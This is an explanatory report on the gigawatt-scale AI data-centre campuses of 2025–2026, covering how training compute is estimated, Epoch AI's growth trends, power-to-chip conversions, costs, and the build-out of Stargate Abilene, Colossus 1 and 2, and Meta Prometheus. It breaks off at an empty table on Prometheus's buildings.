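# Gigawatt-scale AI clusters of 2025–2026 and the training runs they make possible

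## Training compute and the growth trend to be tested

A gigawatt-scale AI cluster is a data-centre campus with roughly a gigawatt of electrical capacity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The first such campuses came into use in 2026. They include Stargate Abilene in Texas, where OpenAI is the main user; New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic; Meta's Prometheus in Ohio; and Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). AI companies use these sites to run existing models for customers and to train new ones. For years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew four to five times a year. It has grown much more slowly since early 2025, but the new campuses may have enough capacity to restore the earlier pace.

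### What a training run is

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and a training run sets their values. In the first stage, called pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well enough to generate it.

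Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as a programming problem with tests or a mathematics problem with a known answer. Successful attempts receive a reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that similar attempts become more frequent. Until the first "reasoning" models of late 2024, pretraining took nearly all the computation in a run. Developers have since used much more computation for reinforcement learning.

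Both stages consist of arithmetic, so one unit covers both. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This total stays the same if a developer uses half as many chips for twice as many days. FLOP also measure the same amount of arithmetic on any equipment, while counts of chips, dollars or megawatt-hours do not, because each generation of chips does more arithmetic for the same money and power. Researchers write these large numbers with an exponent, so 5e26 means 5 followed by 26 zeros. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed.

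The total compute attributed to a model depends partly on convention. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the standard database, counts pretraining and all later tuning of the same model. It leaves out the experiments that come before the final run, which can use more compute than the run itself. Epoch AI, the nonprofit research institute that maintains the database, concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. A company's computing capacity can therefore grow quickly while its largest run shrinks.

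### Two ways to estimate a run

Few developers publish the training compute of their best models, so outsiders work it out. Where they know the size of the model and of its training data, they use

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token in pretraining. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds 4. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP, the value in Epoch AI's table of large models. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the formula then counts only that fraction. The formula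 fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model has to generate long attempts before it can learn from them.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that training achieves. It is commonly assumed to be 40%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. GPT-4 is a useful worked example. The usual account, based on leaks, is that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the run at 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 3.12e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the format generally used at the time.

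- All chips at peak speed: 25,000 × 3.12e14 = 7.8e18 FLOP/s.
- Duration: 95 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.2e6 seconds.
- Total at full speed: 7.8e18 × 8.2e6 = 6.4e25 FLOP.
- Total at a utilisation of one third: 2.1e25 FLOP.

Epoch AI's estimate, also from hardware and duration, is 2.1e25. Using 40% instead of one third, the answer would be 2.6e25. Because of that sensitivity, Epoch prefers to count operations from parameters and tokens when it can, as Our World in Data explains. That method can't be used for a data centre that has not yet produced a model, so every figure for what a gigawatt site could deliver comes from the hardware formula.

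When outsiders know neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI infers its training compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its database labels an entry "confident" if Epoch considers it accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. Because these ranges are so wide, comparing two individual models can easily mislead, and a trend across dozens of models is more reliable.

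### The growth of four to five times a year

Epoch AI plots each model's training compute against its publication date on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and takes the growth rate from the slope. The result depends on which models are included, and Epoch tried several selections in its analysis of data up to May 2024. "Notable" models are those that were highly cited, set a benchmark record, were historically important or had many users. The "running top ten" contains each model that ranked among the ten largest at its release.

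| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Running top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Running top ten, after a slowdown around 2018 | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Running top ten among language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Epoch summarised all this as growth of 4–5x a year, a range that involves some judgement. The recent rate is 4.2x without two versions of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, and 3.3x with them. Epoch left them out of the 4.2x figure because most of their compute went into simulated games. The 4–5x range does fit the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-3, from May 2020, took 3e23 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year from there predicts 1e25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5x predicts 3e25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4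 lies between the two. Later growth figures are similar. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used 4.6x, and the institute's current headline figure for frontier language models is about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts and found that each year chips became 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Run length cannot keep growing at that rate. A run that took 95 days in 2022 would take about seventeen months in 2026, and competitors would release several newer models before it finished. If run length stays constant and chips keep improving at 1.41x per year, sustaining compute growth of 4–5x per year requires about 2.8 to 3.5 times as many chips every year, and therefore much bigger sites.

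### The largest runs so far

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 5e26 FLOP and, as late as September 2026, still named it as the largest known run. The estimate is a soft one. Epoch AI started from what it knew of the previous model, Grok 3, and from xAI's often vague statements about how far it had scaled up, and arrived at 246 million hours of work by H100 chips, at a cost of $490 million. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 9.9e14 FLOP/s, so that many hours at full speed would yield 8.8e26 FLOP. To get 5e26 out of them, xAI would have needed a utilisation of 57%, which is high. At 40% the same hours give 3.5e26.

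The largest estimate is now almost 1e27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of 2026, which is nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) attributes the figure to a graphic by Aatish Bhatia, published in the *New York Times* in October 2026, that draws on Epoch's estimates. Info Data also reports that this is over 50 million times the compute of GPT-1 in 2018. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites the same graphic's figure of 18 quintillion operations for GPT-1, and 50 million times that is 9e26.

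Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6e26 FLOP, almost exactly the level that growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 would have reached. Over the next twenty months, the record for training compute about doubled, while the trend would have raised it at least tenfold.

### The trend line to the end of 2027

The trend's projected value is the starting compute multiplied by the annual growth factor raised to the number of years. Grok 4 is a convenient starting point because it was a record-holder of its time and has a published estimate, 5e26 FLOP. Its release was 1.48 years before the end of 2026. Growth of 4x a year over that period multiplies compute by 4^1.48 = 7.8, which gives 3.9e27 FLOP. Growth of 5x a year multiplies it by 10.8, which gives 5.4e27 FLOP. One more year multiplies these results by another 4 and 5, respectively. The same calculation from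 GPT-4, at 2.1e25 FLOP in March 2023, covers 3.8 years to the end of 2026.

| Starting point | Growth per year | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 4x | 3.9e27 | 1.6e28 |
| Grok 4 | 5x | 5.4e27 | 2.7e28 |
| GPT-4 | 4x | 4.1e27 | 1.6e28 |
| GPT-4 | 5x | 9.5e27 | 4.8e28 |

Projecting from GPT-4 gives higher figures than projecting from Grok 4, slightly higher at 4x annual growth and three quarters higher at 5x, because the record grew only 3.9x a year between the two models. A projection from Grok 4 leaves out any shortfall that had built up by July 2025, so it is the easier test to pass. The starting values are uncertain, so the test uses round numbers of about 4e27 to 5e27 FLOP for the end of 2026 and about 1.5e28 to 2.5e28 FLOP for the end of 2027. Applying Epoch's 5x rate from GPT-4 would require nearly twice as much.

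A trend line that starts at Grok 4 and grows 4–5x a year reaches 2.9e27 to 3.9e27 FLOP by mid-October 2026. GPT-6 Astra's training compute was between a quarter and a third of that. At this growth rate, training compute doubles every five to six months, so a run at half the trend's level is about half a year behind it.

### The argument under test

The case for a return to the trend rests on the capacity of the new sites. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which a gigawatt campus at full draw uses in thirteen days. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could already complete around 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the time OpenAI needed for one. A single run using all that compute would total about 1.5e27 FLOP. Lee expected Colossus 2 to have more than twice Fairwater Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026. One site could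 then do a run of 3e27 FLOP or more, close to the lower end of what the trend requires.

Going from such a calculation to a trained model requires five premises. The first three are multipliers, so if the site is half its assumed size, or the run gets only half the site, the result is halved. The fourth concerns 2027, and the run won't start unless the fifth holds.

1. The sites exist, at the stated size and with their chips installed and running. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, estimates computing capacity equal to 1.1 million H100 chips at that site, on the evidence of satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company statements.

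2. Analysts count operations as they did before. Epoch's database makes no adjustment for number format, as Our World in Data notes, and a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double the count on the same chips.

3. One run gets most of a site. Colossus 2 has three users, according to Epoch AI: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

4. Sites keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That works out at 3.3x a year, which is fast and still short of 4x, so even an unbroken continuation would leave something for longer runs or for several sites working together to supply.

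5. Larger pretraining is worth buying. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had received, yet, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

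## What a gigawatt of AI data centre contains

Companies usually state the size of a campus in gigawatts, but a training run relies on the number of chips available. The number of chips a gigawatt can power depends on which equipment the figure covers and how much power each chip needs.

### IT power, facility power and server power

IT power is the electrical capacity available to AI chips and their servers, as well as networking, storage and management machines. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in power supplies. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation of its data-centre database, calls the ratio of facility power to IT power peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch assumes 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. The ordinary PUE that companies publish is based on energy used over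 a period, and it tends to be lower because cooling draws the most power on only a few hot days. Google's published PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025.

Some companies state a smaller quantity, server power, which leaves out the network and other supporting machines. Epoch sets IT power at 1.14 times server power. SpaceX's stock-market filing describes the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. The cluster then has three sizes:

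- Server power: 210 MW.
- IT power: 210 × 1.14 = 239 MW.
- Facility power, at a ratio of 1.4: 239 × 1.4 = 335 MW.

The largest figure is 60% above the smallest for the same machines, so a site can reach a gigawatt on one measure and not on another. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts that campus at 824 MW of IT power. If facility power is 1.4 times IT power, Abilene's is about 1,150 MW, which makes it a gigawatt site by facility power only. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used facility power when it forecast that five sites would probably pass a gigawatt in 2026. Epoch now ranks sites by IT power, and its latest estimates put only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle above a gigawatt on that measure.

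All these figures are capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that data centres typically draw 60–80% of capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. Nvidia similarly warns that a rack's thermal design power, which engineers use to plan cooling and wiring, does not predict what a workload will draw. Operators reserve enough power at each rack for its peak, but the racks rarely all peak together. Nvidia advertises that its MaxLPS system, which shifts the unused allocation between racks, allows up to 40% more chips within the same site power. The gain is smaller for training than for serving customers, because training needs more power per chip. The number of chips in a gigawatt is therefore partly a design choice, and the conversions below assume conventional planning.

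### From power to chips

The large Nvidia-based sites of 2026 mostly use racks called GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72. According to Nvidia's user guide (2025), the GB200 version has 18 trays that together hold 72 AI chips (GPUs) and 36 ordinary processors. Nine more trays hold switches that connect the GPUs so closely that they work almost as one. Slower links connect the racks to each other.

Each of these GPUs is a package containing two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, so there are twice as many dies as GPUs. Strictly, "GB200" means a unit of two GPUs and one CPU, and a rack holds 36 of these units. But Epoch finds that people in the industry who speak of 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

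The conversion is

packages = IT power ÷ power per rack × 72.

Published figures for rack power differ, mainly because they cover different equipment. Nvidia's user guide gives about 120 kW for a GB200 rack, and Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* gives 125 to 135 kW. For the newer GB300, Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI* lists a design power of 135 kW and peaks of up to 155 kW. These figures exclude the network between racks.

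Two other Nvidia documents include supporting equipment in their power figures. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* specifies 1.2 MW for a unit of eight GB200 racks and its supporting equipment, or 150 kW per rack. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (Yang, 2025) gives 17.6 MW for 128 GB300 racks and 2.0 MW for their supporting equipment, with a total peak of 21.2 MW. These figures can be checked against an actual site by converting the server power in the SpaceX filing to IT power with Epoch's factor of 1.14.

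| Source of the rack power | Network and support included? | kW per rack | Packages per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia user guide, GB200 | No | 120 | 600,000 |
| Lenovo Press, GB300, design power | No | 135 | 530,000 |
| Nvidia SuperPOD, GB200 | Yes | 150 | 480,000 |
| Yang, GB300, continuous | Yes | 153 | 470,000 |
| SpaceX filing, GB200 | Yes | 157 | 460,000 |
| SpaceX filing, GB300 | Yes | 164 | 440,000 |
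| Yang, GB300, peak | Yes | 166 | 430,000 |

The first two rows overstate what a site can hold. Assuming a more cautious 140 to 180 kW per rack, plus 10% for networking, gives 365,000 to 465,000 packages, or 730,000 to 930,000 dies. Nvidia's documents and the SpaceX filing support a count at the top of that range or slightly above it, and none of them gives a rack power near 180 kW. A gigawatt of IT power therefore holds about 430,000 to 480,000 packages in 6,000 to 6,700 racks.

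### H100-equivalents

Sites contain different chips, so Epoch AI measures each site's capacity in H100-equivalents. It adds up the peak speeds of the site's chips and divides by the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, which is 1.979e15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch uses the 8-bit figure because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs now use that format.

Chip makers often advertise twice the speed that training can use. The higher figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the hardware skips parameters that the developer has set to zero, so Epoch halves it. Nvidia lists both 8-bit speeds for the GB200 rack, 7.2e17 FLOP/s with sparsity and 3.6e17 without. The lower figure works out to 5e15 FLOP/s for each of the rack's 72 packages, or 2.53 H100-equivalents. A gigawatt data centre with 430,000 to 480,000 packages therefore has 1.1 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and the more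 cautious range of package counts gives 0.9 to 1.2 million.

Epoch's figures for individual sites are similar. Abilene has 1.24 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power, and Colossus 2 has 1.18 million. This agreement is weak confirmation, since Epoch often calculates chip counts from power, or power from chip counts, with the same kind of overhead factors. The type of chip makes a larger difference. New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, has 0.79 million per gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the first 100,000 H100s at xAI's older Memphis site needed 139 MW of IT power, or 0.72 million H100s per gigawatt.

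H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed. A GB300 rack and a GB200 rack both count as 182 H100-equivalents because they have the same 8-bit speed, but Nvidia lists 20 terabytes of GPU memory for the GB300 rack and 13.4 for the GB200 rack. This memory has to hold a model's parameters and the working data for every text the model is generating. With about 50% more memory, a GB300 rack can hold a larger model or generate more texts at once, which helps with the long attempts in reinforcement learning.

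The choice of 8-bit arithmetic matters more for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. A GB200 or GB300 package equals about 2.5 H100s in either 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia lists the Rubin GPU at 1.75e16 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, equal to 8.8 H100s, and 4e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit, equal to 4.0 H100s. A forecast for 2027 in H100-equivalents can therefore be more than twice as high if it uses 8-bit figures instead of 16-bit ones.

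Estimates of how many Rubin GPUs fit in a gigawatt also differ. Nvidia's specification lists 40,000 for a 100 MW site that uses MaxLPS, equivalent to 400,000 per gigawatt. The manufacturer Foxconn expects 3,557 racks per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, or 256,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. Foxconn's estimate works out to 281 kW per rack, while Nvidia's design power for the rack is 227 kW. The difference is about what cooling and supporting equipment would need, so Foxconn is probably counting facility power. At 8-bit precision, the two estimates correspond to 3.5 million and 2.3 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

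### How Epoch AI estimates a site

Few companies publish the number of chips at a site, so Epoch AI infers it from what outsiders can see. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and at most large sites the cooling equipment stands outside the building or on its roof. Epoch buys satellite images, identifies the type of equipment and counts the units and their fans. From the specifications of several hundred cooling products it has worked out how capacity depends on the number and diameter of the fans and the floor area of the unit. The estimate is then

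IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at a Google building in Omaha. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Permits also help where cooling is hard to assess. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and size. Operators often size the generators to carry the whole site, although this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Where a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip and by 1.14. It trusts this method more than the one based on cooling. For Abilene, six estimates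 from different kinds of evidence ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

Epoch reports that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 1,000 MW, that range is roughly 710 to 1,400 MW. The order of two sites of similar size is therefore uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from early November, put New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 at 946 MW, a gap far smaller than the error. (Epoch has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW.) The cooling model was more accurate in Epoch's own checks, giving 77% to 118% of the reference values, but Epoch had tuned it partly on those values.

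Larger errors come from misidentified equipment. Epoch initially mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat. Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious cooling equipment from above, so the model doesn't cover them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's public documentation doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder to repeat.

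The method is still precise enough to catch a large exaggeration. Elon Musk presented Colossus 2 as a gigawatt site in January 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 MW. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly three, well beyond the usual error.

The factor of 1.4 applies to power, and converting power into computing capacity adds further uncertainty. Where Epoch doesn't know which chips a site contains, it assumes the owner installed the chips it had acquired a quarter earlier. Epoch then divides the site's IT power by the rated power of one chip, scaled up to allow for the rest of the server and the network. For Nvidia chips, it calculates the server's share of this allowance from data sheets, and for other chips it uses a single factor of 1.74 for server and network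 together. If Epoch gets the chip generation wrong, its capacity estimate will be wrong even if its power estimate is right.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility connections. The cost per gigawatt of facility power is typically about $30 billion, because part of the electricity goes to cooling and losses. Epoch's November 2025 estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing by 1.14 converts this to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the estimate has hardly changed.

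The brokerage Bernstein estimated the cost at about $35 billion per gigawatt, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It put each GB200 rack at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. At that price, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, or 427,000 packages, close to the number derived from rack power. Nvidia's own estimate was higher, at $50–60 billion per gigawatt, and Bernstein suspected that Nvidia had later, more expensive generations of chips in mind. Foxconn's estimate for Rubin supports that explanation, at $47 billion per gigawatt, including about $32 billion for racks at $9.1 million each.

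Electricity is a small part of the expense. Foxconn expects a gigawatt of Rubin hardware to use $1.3 billion of electricity a year and to lose about six times that much in value. Idle chips therefore cost their owner nearly as much as chips training a model.

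## The Nvidia-based sites: Abilene, Colossus 2, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta

Of the five largest AI data centres of late 2026, all but New Carlisle use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. In Epoch AI's ranking from the end of November, these four sites have 3.4 GW of IT power in total, more than a fifth of the 15.7 GW at all 99 sites it covers. The last column below gives the approximate number of Blackwell packages at each site, calculated by dividing its H100-equivalents by 2.53.

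| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 583,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 403,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 304,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 304,000 |

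Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually within 10 km, and have the same chip owner or operator, even if no network connects them. Each total is therefore an upper limit on the hardware that one training run could use at the site. Some totals also include buildings that nobody has confirmed are running, because Epoch adds each building on the date it expects the building to open.

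### Stargate Abilene

Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, is building the Abilene campus. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI calls the campus a Stargate site, after the $500 billion joint venture announced in January 2025. But heise online reported in *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* that Oracle and OpenAI were building it outside that venture, without SoftBank, a partner in the venture.

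The plan was for eight identical buildings with 50,000 GB200s each. heise online counts each GB200 as a unit with two GPUs, for a total of 800,000 GPUs, while Epoch AI counts each as one GPU, for a total of 400,000. Only Epoch AI's total fits the 1,200 MW that the partners planned for the entire campus, including cooling. At 120 kW per rack of 72 GPUs, the racks alone would need 1,330 MW for 800,000 GPUs. They would need 667 MW for 400,000, which leaves power for cooling and other equipment.

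Land clearing for the first two buildings began around the end of May 2024, and Oracle started delivering racks in June 2025. Thousands of people worked around the clock on these buildings, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects and their power supply. On 30 September 2025, a year after the walls had started to go up, Crusoe announced that the first phase was live. Epoch AI counts only Building 1 as open from then, because satellite images still showed trucks and construction equipment at Building 2. It dates the opening of Building 2 to 24 December, the completion date in a Texas building filing.

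The partners had aimed to finish all eight buildings by mid-2026, but the other six took longer than planned. By late March, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above, and Epoch AI had counted them as running from 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational in Abilene, which is the IT power of two buildings. Epoch's *Changelog* records that it moved the date for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May that day, and that after reviewing Buildings 7 and 8 it moved their date from July to November.

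Better evidence came in September, when Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, totaling 618 MW. That matches Crusoe's figure of 103 MW per building. Magouyrk gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimates that they opened on 1 November, because Building 8 in March looked about the same as Building 3 had in September 2025, and Epoch had expected Building 3 to take seven more months. Epoch now thinks Building 3 took eight, which would put the last opening in late November. The confirmed capacity is 618 MW, or 764,000 H100-equivalents, and the full 824 MW is a reasonable inference.

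Abilene gets its electricity from gas turbines on the campus and from the grid, which includes local wind power. A 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings, and a 1 GW substation looked finished in July 2026. OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, it decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site with Crusoe. OpenAI's part of Abilene will therefore probably stay at its present size, even if the number of chips next door doubles.

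### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

xAI, which merged into SpaceX in February 2026, made its name as a builder with the first Colossus. It converted a former Electrolux building in Memphis into what was then the largest AI training cluster. The work took 122 days, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2 first gigawatt datacenter*. By early September 2024 it had 100,000 H100s running. The company saved time by using an existing building and by not waiting for the grid. Cleanview found that the site started up four months after the first mobile gas generators arrived. Eight months after that, it was receiving 150 MW from the local utility and had asked for another 150 MW.

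Colossus 1 grew to 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and 30,000 GB200s by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered its estimate to 209,000 H100-equivalents for part of autumn 2025, when xAI removed some chillers while installing large cooling towers.

Work on Colossus 2, also in Memphis, began in February 2025. Epoch AI reconstructs three stages from satellite images and SpaceX's stock-market filing:

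- October 2025: 110,000 GB200s, 239 MW of IT power, 278,000 H100-equivalents.
- April 2026: another 110,000 chips, all GB300s, for a total of 490 MW and 556,000 H100-equivalents.
- June 2026: at least 220,000 more GB300s, for a total of 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents.

The first cluster took less than eight months from land clearing, half the time Abilene needed for one building. Epoch is less certain about the June stage, because the filing described it as the next phase of expansion. Epoch checked the 946 MW figure against the equipment on the site and found cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and generators for about 900 MW, both well within the usual error.

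Epoch AI's chart of 6 November still gave 946 MW, and the newer figure of 1,246 MW comes from its end-of-November ranking. The ranking can't be earlier, because it lists Prometheus at 676 MW, which Epoch's timeline for that site reaches only on 30 November. The extra 300 MW is about half what Epoch had expected a third building to add by February 2027, so part of that building may have opened early.

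Reports on the construction work make this plausible. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) describe a new building at Colossus 2, nicknamed MiniHard, that was under construction in June and took about five months to build. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on such projects and has long been optimistic about Musk's sites. Chip counts also fit the higher estimate. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company planned to add 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year and reach nearly 1.44 million, so it had about 780,000 in September. Epoch's figures for the two Colossus sites imply 670,000 GPUs in June and about 813,000 in late November.

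The planned addition of 660,000 GPUs would need 1.5 GW of IT power, more than all of Colossus 2 has now. This assumes 164 kW per GB300 rack, which is the 144 kW of server power in the SpaceX filing times Epoch's factor of 1.14. Between June and late November, Epoch's estimate for the site rose by the equivalent of about 143,000 GPUs. Unless SpaceXAI has put large numbers of chips elsewhere, it had installed at most about a fifth of the planned addition with a month of the year left.

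Musk's announcements have been early before. When he presented Colossus 2 as a gigawatt site in January 2026, it was advertised as having 550,000 Blackwell chips, according to the technology site 3DTested. Epoch's estimates did not reach that number until the autumn.

#### Power from across the state line

Most of the site's early power came from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state border from Memphis. xAI bought a former Duke Energy power-plant site there and installed gas turbines. According to Cleanview, it sends the electricity to the data-centre buildings over its own medium-voltage lines. Epoch AI suggests that the company may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

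Many of the turbines were temporary, and Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes the conflict they caused over permits and pollution. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the company had installed turbines without proper permits and was violating the Clean Air Act. ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе* (2026) reported in August that SpaceXAI had agreed to remove 69 temporary turbines and would replace them with others of the same kind. The company is also building a 1.2 GW power plant, which Morales says it needs to bring the additional chips fully online.

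Power supply therefore limits how much of the hardware can run. At a ratio of 1.4, 1,246 MW of IT power corresponds to 1,740 MW of facility power, and the new plant alone would cover about two thirds of that. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that these sites are built so quickly that builders often find the power during construction. They also report that SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2. These could run the whole site for more than three hours, but they only store energy, and their main use is to smooth the sudden swings in demand that a large training run causes.

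Expansion continues despite local opposition. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reported that Musk announced the two buildings in late October, days before voters in several parts of the United States rejected data-centre projects.

#### Capacity for rent

xAI built both sites to train its own Grok models, but other companies now use much of the hardware. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs. It started using part of Colossus 2 in June. Cursor has access through a partnership with SpaceX. From July, Reflection AI, a developer of open models, was to pay $150 million a month for GB300s at Colossus 2, according to Saleem, in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs*. The contract is worth $6.3 billion, so it would run for three and a half years.

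Technical trouble may explain part of the change. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses working together but ran into communication delays and problems with mixed hardware. techyes' *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 AI data center* relays the report, which also puts Anthropic's payments at $15 billion a year and Google's at $920 million a month. The explanation is technically credible because chips in a large training run repeatedly exchange results and wait for the slowest, so mixing H100s, H200s and GB200s wastes some of the speed of the newest ones.

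Even so, Colossus 1 had worked as a single cluster. In February 2025, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs there. The difficulty seems to have been combining different chips and distant buildings, and Colossus 2 has only GB200s and GB300s.

### Meta Prometheus

Prometheus is the hardest of the four sites to count. Meta has had data centres in New Albany, Ohio, since 2017, and it assembled the AI site there from whatever it could get ready quickly. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October 2026, describes a site that runs the full length of a business park and combines ordinary data centres, space that Meta rents from the operators QTS and Vantage, and weatherproof tents. Epoch lists 27 buildings and assumes they contain B300s, the GPUs in GB300 racks.

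| Buildings | Type | Start of operation | Total IT power from then |
|---|---|---|---|
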